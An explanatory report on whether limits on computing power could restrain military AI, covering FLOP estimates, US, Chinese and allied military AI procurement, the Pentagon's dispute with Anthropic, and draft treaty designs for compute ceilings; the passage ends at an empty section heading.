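# Compute governance and AI in state military planning

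## The basics of computing power, military AI and arms control

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines military AI as artificial intelligence that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use. This broad definition covers both a chatbot that drafts memos at a headquarters and a drone that picks its own targets. Agreements to limit military AI are hard to verify because a weapon with advanced software can look identical to one without it. A photograph may show a drone's cameras, but not the program that acts on the pictures. Inspecting the software does not solve the problem because, as Lamberth and Scharre observe in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a state could load a different version after the inspectors leave, which is much quicker than building another missile.

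Compute governance means rules that act on AI through the chips and data centres it runs on, rather than through its software. Outsiders have some chance of seeing or counting the chips, as well as the buildings, cooling and electricity that large numbers of them need. Whether such rules could restrain an army depends first on how much computing its AI needs and where that computing happens, and only then on diplomacy.

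### Counting compute

Compute is the computing power used to build or run an AI system. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. The word can also mean the chips themselves or their speed, according to a footnote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. Amounts of compute are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A FLOP count is the total number of operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a university textbook, warns students about this.

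Training is the computation that produces an AI model from data. It produces a very long list of parameters, which the USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, defines as the learned numerical values that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. For a language model, the data is text, cut into tokens (whole words or pieces of words). The computer predicts the next token, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly and moves on to the next piece of text. The first stage of training uses the most computation, occupying tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Inference is the computation done each time somebody uses the finished model.

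A rule of thumb gives the size of a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. Running the data forward through the model takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more. The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, recommends the same formula to companies that must report their training compute in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

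At six FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs each sustained between 380 and 430 trillion FLOP per second during training, roughly 40% of their theoretical peak. At about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, 10,000 of these chips would finish the training in about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days.

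The calculation also works in reverse, which is more interesting for arms control. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time gives the training compute, without any need to see the model. The European Commission accepts this method too, provided estimates are accurate to within 30%. An outsider who knew that a rival had 10,000 such chips and 18 days to use them could calculate that any model trained on them took at most about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the total if every chip ran at its theoretical maximum speed.

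A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of its network, so the convention when estimating training compute is to count only the parameters active for each token, as the estimates in *ÜberWeb* (2026) do. A model with 700 billion parameters that activates 70 billion at a time takes about as much compute to train as the model above. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the European Commission does not require the developer to count the compute that went into the stronger model. A distilled model can therefore have a low compute count even if its abilities took another laboratory a lot of compute to develop.

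The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of that report on the legal blog Inside Privacy. A run of that size uses 16 times as much compute as the worked example and would take the same 10,000 chips more than nine months.

Regulators care about such totals because training compute is a rough guide to a model's ability. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which the Commission cites for its formula, a model's error in predicting text fell smoothly but slowly as compute rose. Ten times the compute cut the error by about 12%. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues still consider training compute the best measure available before a model's release. But they report that its link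 with ability has weakened, partly because developers now get better answers by using more compute when a model runs.

### The cost of using a model

Inference needs only the forward part of the work, so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, against six in training. A single answer uses very little compute compared with a training run, but total inference compute overtakes training compute once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, which is 45 trillion in the example. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that most of the world's AI compute already went to inference by early 2024. The share may have grown since, because newer "reasoning" systems write out long intermediate steps before they answer. However, *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of existing compute thresholds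 (amounts of compute above which a rule applies), found that all of them count training compute and none attaches any duty to inference.

Developers can also make the opposite trade, using more compute in training so that the model needs less in use. Van Duijn and colleagues teach the rule of thumb that about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. The example above has more than 200, and Meta's small Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, had about 1,900. The extra training makes a small model perform like a larger one, which is useful to an army that wants to run AI on a vehicle with a limited battery.

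### Four kinds of military AI

Armed forces use AI for very different jobs, and the compute goes to different places.

Office and planning assistants are language models that summarise reports, draft orders and compare plans. A defence ministry can license a commercial model or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public. Either way, another organisation has already paid for the training, so the ministry needs compute mainly to run the model in data centres.

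Intelligence and targeting support means software that sorts through satellite images, intercepted messages and sensor reports, and may propose targets to a commander. Here too, most of the compute is used in data centres while the software is running. Demand depends on the volume of incoming material rather than the number of staff at work, so it would probably rise steeply in a war.

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision. Their developers train the software beforehand, but in the field the computing has to happen on the device, because an enemy can jam the link to a data centre. The device need not have much computing power. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates that an object-recognition program guiding a civilian vehicle for four hours performs about 10^16 to 10^17 operations in total. Averaged over the four hours, that is less than 2% of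 the sustained speed of one data-centre chip. Training a 70-billion-parameter model took at least 60 million times as many operations. A fast missile with several sensors would need more computing than a car, but it could use many times more and still need far less than training did. Sastry and colleagues argue for compute governance in general, but they accept that small, specialised military systems probably need a different kind of rule.

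Cyber operations use AI to find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, or defend against such attacks. In one competition, an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers with links to states actively use general-purpose models. A model's skill at cyber operations comes largely from its general coding ability, which is strongest in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Training therefore takes most of the computing power, at least for a state that builds its own model. The rest is used in data centres to run agents as they try one line of attack after another.

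The boundaries between military uses of AI are not firm. One model might draft a logistics plan and look for vulnerabilities in a rival's network, using the same chips. But a rule on large training runs would be much more likely to cover a cyber model that a state trains itself than the software in a drone.

### What arms control can limit, and how states check

Lamberth and Scharre define arms control as agreements between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or employment of weapons. An agreement can apply at any of those stages. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applies early, by keeping most states from acquiring the underlying technology. The conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions forbid states to make or stockpile them. New START capped the numbers of American and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026. Other agreements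 restrict only how a weapon is used. The Hague Convention of 1907, for example, allowed military aircraft but forbade the bombing of undefended cities. The equivalents for AI would be a cap on the size of training runs, a ban on making some type of autonomous weapon, a ceiling on the number of military chips, and a rule that a human must approve each strike. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and notifications, are more modest and lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting any weapon.

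States comply with arms control agreements mostly because they fear that a rival will respond to a breach in kind, and this fear deters them only if the rival can detect the breach. Verification is how one party checks that another is complying. A state's own satellites and spies are sometimes enough, as they were for the first American and Soviet limits on missiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on inspectors, but the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Fujimoto and Benz expect verification to be even harder for military AI.

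The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that successful verification has needed physical evidence that experts from both sides could test. The treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but permitted another, the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has such an instrument for software. Researchers are learning to trace what happens inside an AI model, but their methods do not yet yield evidence that every expert, let alone every government, would accept.

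States can sometimes avoid having to verify a weapon's software by limiting something they can see. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of swarms of small drones that hunt people. A treaty could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI, so that inspectors would not need to check their software. States could also set rules for visible behaviour, such as how an uncrewed ship approaches other vessels. Limits on chips are another option, but they would require inspection, and the openness that reassures one side may also reveal the other's weaknesses.

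Governments and researchers have drawn four policies from this. Fujimoto and Benz favour research aimed at limiting and monitoring military compute specifically. Their hypothesis, which they want others to test, is that compute is a better indicator of danger in military AI than in AI generally. Lamberth and Scharre consider a total ban on military AI unworkable but think states could agree to prohibit certain uses. Sastry and colleagues describe how the United States has tried since October 2022 to stay ahead by denying China advanced chips, particularly because of concern about China's military capabilities. The fourth policy is a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The choice among these policies depends on several disputed questions. Does military advantage require large amounts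 of compute? Can outsiders find military computing, distinguish it from civilian computing and inspect it without learning secrets? Are defence ministries' AI programmes contributing to an arms race, or making a crisis more likely to end in war?

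## What defence ministries are building and whose computers they use

Companies own most of the world's AI compute, so defence ministries mostly buy or rent what they need. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known estimate, based on records of 500 large AI computers. Companies held about 40% of their total computing performance in 2019 and about 80% by March 2025, with governments and universities holding most of the rest. The largest publicly owned machine was El Capitan, which the US Energy Department uses chiefly to simulate nuclear weapons. It had roughly a fifth of the performance of Colossus, the data centre in Memphis where the company xAI trains its Grok models.

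These records cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI compute, and secret military computers are probably missing. They also sort computers by owner rather than user, so a server that an army rents from Amazon counts as private. The military share is therefore unknown and can't be inferred from the public share of about a fifth.

### The American programme

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). He named seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader who must report progress every month and show a first result within six months.

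| Project | Purpose | Where most of the compute is probably used |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology firms test ways of fighting with and against AI | On drones and other devices |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target | Data centres, with some computers near the fighting |
| Ender's Foundry | Simulated combat | Data centres |
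| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence about an enemy into weapons "in hours not years" | Data centres |
| Project Grant | Replacing "static" deterrence with "dynamic pressure", which Hegseth did not explain | Unknown |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for three million military and civilian staff | Data centres |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work | Data centres |

Hegseth gave no compute figures, so the right-hand column is an inference from each project's purpose. He also said that a classified annex covers further AI initiatives.

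In the memorandum's one paragraph on compute, Hegseth promised "substantial resources" to expand it "from datacenters to the edge", the edge being the computers in vehicles, ships and soldiers' equipment. He expected much of the money to come from elsewhere. The Pentagon would form partnerships to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies were investing in AI, and it would use a research computing platform that the government is building under a programme called the Genesis Mission. The Pentagon has already been buying cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle since December 2022, under contracts worth up to $9 billion in total.

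It is hard to tell from the US defence budget how much compute the Pentagon is buying. For the fiscal year ending in September 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy, the first time it had listed autonomy separately. About $9.4 billion of this was for uncrewed aircraft, $1.2 billion for software to make different systems work together, and only about $200 million for AI and automation technology itself. These figures can't be converted into a number of chips, because an aircraft's price includes its onboard computer, cloud services and software licences fall under other headings, and some programmes are secret.

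The Army is also offering companies land on its bases. *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reports that an earlier call for ideas from industry drew 200 proposals. On 19 November 2026 the Army invited bids to build power plants and data centres there, according to *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (J News Network, 2026). *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) lists nine sites in nine states, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Hood in Texas. Leases would run for 25 years, with a possible extension, and bids close on 18 January 2027.

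The terms suggest that the Army wants electricity at least as much as computing. It prefers a power plant with a data centre beside it and will consider a power plant alone, but it will reject any bid for a data centre alone. Developers must also be able to power the base for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*). The Army's notice describes the data centres as "commercial" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*), so a data centre on a base could be used for civilian work.

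### New models within 30 days

Hegseth also ordered officials to arrange with AI companies for their newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and to make speed of delivery a main criterion in choosing suppliers. The order makes the Pentagon dependent on the few companies that keep producing frontier models, because a model the Pentagon trained itself would soon fall behind theirs.

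The Pentagon's own procedures are much slower. Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer to approve software for their networks. Courtney adds that the Army needs a separate approval when a model moves from a headquarters cloud to a computer in the field. Hegseth created a board that can waive some of the rules, but Courtney objects that it deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused a delay.

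GenAI.mil has nonetheless spread quickly, reaching almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to the trade publication Nextgov. Serving them may not take many chips. If each user processes 20,000 tokens a day on a model with 70 billion active parameters, at two operations per parameter per token, the total is about 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP a day. At the speed Meta sustained in training, 140 data-centre chips could perform that work. Chips run less efficiently when answering questions than in training, and demand peaks during office hours, so the true requirement might be ten times higher. That would still be well below the 10,000 chips in the earlier training example. AI agents that work for hours without a break would need many more chips.

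The number of users also overstates how much the work has changed. One official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that GenAI.mil could not read the official's inbox or connect to other software. With a private subscription at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

### Anthropic, Maven and the Iran war

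Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The memorandum's most disputed instruction gave officials 180 days to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The San Francisco company Anthropic had already refused such a clause. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later set out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

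American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let military users analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations with Claude, but it banned using the model for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction so that Claude could be added to GenAI.mil. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing laws had not foreseen the surveillance AI makes possible.

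On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a legal category meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or subvert military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

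Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He made the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei about contract wording, telling him they were "very close".

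The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the ban, and the war was still going on nine months later. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps commanders find and choose targets. Claude, one of its components, sorted and analysed information. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. It is not publicly known how many of those targets the software proposed, how many were already on planners' lists, or what difference Claude made. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that such systems generate as many targets as possible, which leaves open whether more strikes bring victory.

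Anthropic could not have said much about Claude's part either. Lin found it undisputed that the company hands over a finished model, which runs on the systems of the Pentagon or its contractors. Anthropic cannot see what users ask, alter the model or shut it down. Its limits on use existed only in the contract, and it had no technical way to enforce them. In June 2026 Amodei said he did not know whether Claude had played any part in a strike on an Iranian school.

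The courts divided over the designation. In March Lin temporarily blocked most of the government's measures, but on 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation made under the other law. The appeals judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtains "vital AI technology" during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. A month later the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation it had declined to suspend (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed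 similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Supporters of the Pentagon believe Lin gave too little weight to its need for certainty. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. The appeals court's majority also worried that an overly restricted model might stop working during an operation. That worry seems to be about restrictions trained into a model, which stay with it wherever it runs. Switching a model off remotely is a separate matter, and Lin found that Anthropic could not do this. The Pentagon can test for built-in restrictions before it deploys a model, and Lin noted that its file did not explain why such tests would be inadequate.

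Michael conceded a different mistake, telling reporters in September that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and would have had a problem with any supplier that fell behind. By then it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models. Maven had switched months earlier and now ran models from OpenAI and xAI. The last removals of Claude missed their end-of-August target because it was built into several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a South Korean article based on BBC reporting.

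The Pentagon was able to replace Anthropic with some months and a good deal of work, but it used other companies' models rather than one of its own. It therefore still depends on the few firms with enough compute to train frontier models. Their leverage comes mostly from future models. A company that falls out with the Pentagon cannot take back a model already running on military computers, but it can withhold the next one, and under Hegseth's 30-day rule the lack of a new model would soon matter. News reports that Lin cited say that by April, barely two months into the ban, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, which suggests how strong the attraction of a new model is.

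American officials may already see private data centres as part of the country's military strength. According to Iran Herald's *Musks Grok AI helped fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*, the Pentagon's AI chief compared xAI's data centres to munitions plants in a sworn declaration. The declaration supported the government's attempt to intervene in a lawsuit over the Memphis site. The article is a reprint from RT, a Russian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the subject, so the comparison needs checking against the court filing.

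### China's purchases

The Chinese government's policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian companies and universities to work for the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Official texts describe the goal as "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is used in everything from command to weapons. These texts do not list the computers the PLA uses, so outside researchers have turned to procurement notices.

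McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. State-owned defence groups and universities with long military ties were the leading suppliers, but most of the 338 organisations that won more than one contract were newer kinds of supplier with no declared state ownership. The Chinese system therefore looks more like the American one than its state ownership might suggest. The count omits the PLA's most sensitive purchases, which the PLA does not publish, and does not measure the contracts' value or the compute involved.

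The PLA can adapt models that others have paid to train. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted one of Meta's early open-weight Llama models for intelligence work. The model had 13 billion parameters, and Meta had trained it on at least a trillion tokens, which takes about 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The Chinese researchers added 100,000 records of military dialogue. If each record was 1,000 tokens long, one pass through them took about 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP, a ten-thousandth as much. A single modern data-centre chip could do that in five and a half hours.

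By 2025, DeepSeek's open-weight models gave the PLA a strong Chinese alternative to foreign ones. Reuters, in *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025), found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models, and only one that mentioned those of its rival Alibaba. Tenders show what military units wanted to buy, which may differ from what they received and used.

Reuters found patents and papers in which researchers at Chinese military-linked universities described using Nvidia's A100 chip. The United States has barred its sale to China since 2022, but the researchers may have bought the chips before the ban. Some suppliers to the PLA advertised that they used only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's. It is not known how many advanced chips the PLA has or how much it uses the data centres of Chinese cloud companies.

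### Other armed forces

In 2024 France's defence ministry ordered its own supercomputer for classified AI work, Asgard, from the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms company Orange. It stands in a military fort just outside Paris and is not connected to the internet. The ministry can use it without sending secrets to a cloud company, though it still needed an American firm to build it.

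In September 2025 Britain's defence ministry agreed to pay Google £400 million for a cloud service that runs in Britain, cut off from Google's public network. Its isolation is similar to that of France's system, but Google controls more of the technology.

Israel has relied on ordinary commercial clouds, where the supplier keeps more control. The Associated Press (2025), in *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war*, reported that in March 2024 the Israeli military used AI from Microsoft and OpenAI nearly 200 times as much as it had just before the attack of 7 October 2023. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after reports that Israeli intelligence had used its cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls. A company that runs the computers can end a military customer's access at once, but one that has only supplied a model, as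 Anthropic had to the Pentagon, cannot.

In Ukraine, where both sides jam radio links, much of the new computing is on the drones themselves. In 2025 the Pentagon paid for 33,000 guidance kits from the American-German company Auterion. The kits are small computers that let a Ukrainian drone follow its target after it loses contact with the pilot. Russia also puts computers on its drones, using foreign parts. That same year, Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Russian V2U drone and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computing module that Nvidia sells for civilian robots, mounted on a circuit board from a Chinese company.

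## The case for limiting military AI through computing power

The strongest case for compute governance rests on the premises that the most dangerous military AI needs a great deal of compute, and that outsiders can see, count and withhold compute more easily than any other input to AI. If both are true, states that cannot inspect each other's software could limit each other's chips instead and gain much of the same safety. The argument concerns large-scale military AI, where companies train models on tens of thousands of chips and armed forces may soon run very large numbers of agents on them. Supporters mostly accept that no rule about data centres would have kept a small Nvidia module out of a Russian drone.

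The evidence that capable AI needs large amounts of compute comes almost entirely from civilian models. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew 350 million-fold in 13 years. Computing performance per dollar doubled only about every two years, so developers achieved most of the growth by buying more chips. They would have had little reason to spend that money if small models had worked as well. Among military uses, cyber operations and planning fit this pattern best, because an army wants the most capable general model it can get for those tasks.

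Supporters can strengthen the premise by including inference, which means running a finished model. An army that obtains a finished model still needs chips to run it, and ten times as many agents need roughly ten times as many chips. Most chips that run AI can also train it, according to MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development.) A limit on the number of chips would therefore restrain both training and inference, and inspectors would not have to determine which one the chips were being used for.

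### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why governments can act on compute more easily than on data, algorithms or finished models.

Large amounts of compute are detectable. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced in 2023 needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. That is about as much as 20,000 American homes use. A state could put such a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, though probably at considerable extra cost.

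Computing power is also excludable, which means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, for example by disconnecting it from the network. A model is much harder to withhold. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, and anyone who copies the file has the whole model. Algorithms are no easier to withhold, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

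Compute can be quantified because chips have published speeds, while there is no comparable measure of the skill of a country's programmers. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses this speed as a unit, the "H100-equivalent", for comparing different chips. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the speed is usually multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the length then keeps the same score.

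Finally, very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a data centre, and that governments could stop production altogether in the worst case. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible for the next few years. However, tracking new chips would not locate the roughly 20 million already in use. And because most of these companies are in the United States or its partner countries, China has a strong incentive to build its own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues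 list such "decoupling" among the risks of compute governance.

### Existing compute rules and the military

Governments already impose legal duties on developers that train models with large amounts of compute, but they wrote the rules for companies. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company does the work. A company that puts a model on the civilian market therefore keeps its duties even if an army also uses the model. A defence ministry that trained a model purely for its own use would not put it on the market, and would almost certainly have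 no duties under the Act.

In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required American companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations. Owners of very large clusters, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order did not limit compute, and neither did a separate memorandum Biden issued a year later, which restricted some military and intelligence uses of AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, around the time the largest training runs were probably reaching its 10^26 threshold.

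Neither rule could have reassured a rival state, because companies reported to their own regulators, who had no duty to share the information with Beijing or Moscow.

### Fujimoto and Benz's proposal

Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, propose reversing this arrangement so that states limit and monitor compute only for military AI systems. Limits on general-purpose AI are contentious because they could slow innovation, invade privacy, weaken a country's economy and concentrate power. A rule that applied only to armed forces would avoid much of this, and universities and companies could still train whatever they liked.

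The proposal depends on the hypothesis that compute correlates with specific risks more strongly in military AI than in AI generally. Fujimoto and Benz have not shown this and don't claim to. They ask researchers to test it by measuring how compute affects the abilities behind autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. They write that limits on compute could become the technical basis of an arms control agreement only if the relationship proves robust.

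Even a strong correlation between compute and danger might not be enough to justify a ceiling on compute. A correlation means only that systems with more compute tend to be more dangerous, while a ceiling works only if the systems that states fear most cannot be built or run below it. For example, compute could track risk very well among large planning systems, while a cheap swarm of drones that needed little compute remained more dangerous than any of them.

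### What an agreement would contain

Fujimoto and Benz do not draft a treaty, but Scher and colleagues have drafted one to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at every mental task. Negotiators could adapt much of it to set a ceiling on military AI.

Limits on military computing power would begin with an inventory. The draft gives each government 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The government must list the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, update the list every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip stays on the list until inspectors certify its destruction. A military register with the same cut-off would leave out the computers on drones and vehicles. It would also need a rule for whose chips count as military. A register of the Pentagon's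 own computers, for example, would omit El Capitan, the Energy Department's supercomputer for nuclear-weapons work.

The ceiling could apply to the size of training runs or to the number of chips. A limit on chips is easier to check because inspectors only have to count them, but it controls how fast an army can train a model rather than how large the model can become. For example, a ceiling of 10,000 H100-equivalents is several times what GenAI.mil's chatbots probably need, so office work could continue, but the same chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP within a year. To prevent that even if every chip ran at its theoretical maximum speed, the ceiling would have to be about 3,200 H100-equivalents.

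The limit would also have to keep falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 3,200 chips would have to fall to about 1,100 after one year and 360 after two, and before long it would interfere with the chatbots as well. The draft by Scher and colleagues deals with this by restricting research into better algorithms. A treaty that exempted civilian AI could not do so. The exemption makes a military limit politically attractive, but it would also weaken the limit, because armies would benefit from every improvement that civilian laboratories published.

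Armed forces rent much of their compute, so the agreement would need a rule for commercial data centres. Sastry and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report very large jobs to regulators. The agreement could count the chips used for reported military jobs towards the military total. It would need to limit peak use as well as the yearly average, or a ministry could rent 12,000 chips for a single month and declare an average of 1,000.

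Models that an army buys ready-made are a harder problem. If the treaty counted the supplier's training compute, the Pentagon's commercial models would probably breach any meaningful limit immediately. The Pentagon would have to give them up, or their makers would have to train smaller ones, so the treaty would burden civilian AI after all. If the treaty ignored the supplier's compute, an army could use the best models in the world, and the ceiling would limit only how many copies it ran. That could still be worth having if the main danger came from thousands of agents working at once, but it would not limit how capable each agent was.

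Someone has to keep the register and check it. Scher and colleagues propose a technical body that answers to an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, each with a veto. The head of the body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The two countries would also keep monitoring each other with their own satellites and spies. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow had no such central authority. Each side inspected the other, and under START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, they exchanged the coordinates of their weapons in a classified annex. That model might suit armies better, since the location of their data centres would be as sensitive as that of their weapons. Taiwan would need a place in either arrangement because TSMC is based there. Nuclear inspection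 offers a precedent, as Taiwan admits international inspectors under a separate agreement although it is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Scher and colleagues would answer breaches with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and allow members to disrupt an offending project if those fail. The traditional response to a breach of a military ceiling would be for the other side to abandon its own limit. This deters cheating only if the other side can catch up quickly. New chips would arrive too slowly, because even the richest companies have had to wait months or years for large orders. A government could instead take over civilian data centres, which might close the gap within weeks. But its rival could do the same, and either side could do it without having cheated first.

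### A limit on all large training runs

Other supporters of compute governance would limit every large training run, whoever is responsible for it. Scher and Thiergart examined how states could verify such a limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would combine limits built into chips, a worldwide chip registry and controls on production and export. The draft by Scher and colleagues, which is the most specific, bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those above 10^22. It applies to companies and governments, including their armed forces. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would exceed the 10^24 limit sixfold.

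A universal limit prevents armies from buying more capable models, because no company could train them. Inspectors don't have to tell military chips from civilian ones, but they do have to distinguish training from inference, which is also difficult. A universal limit also has much greater drawbacks than a military-only one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful civilian AI and give up America's lead, and that governments do not currently have the political will for it.

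A universal limit would also do little about the models that armies already have. The draft lets people go on running existing models, so a military could process targets on as many registered chips as it liked. Militaries could often adapt models unnoticed too, since the Chinese military researchers who adapted Llama probably used about a thousandth of the compute that would require approval. A universal limit therefore does more than a military ceiling to hold back future abilities, but less to restrict the scale on which armies use the abilities they have. States worried about both problems would need a universal limit and a military ceiling.

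### Warships, missiles and what the treaties missed

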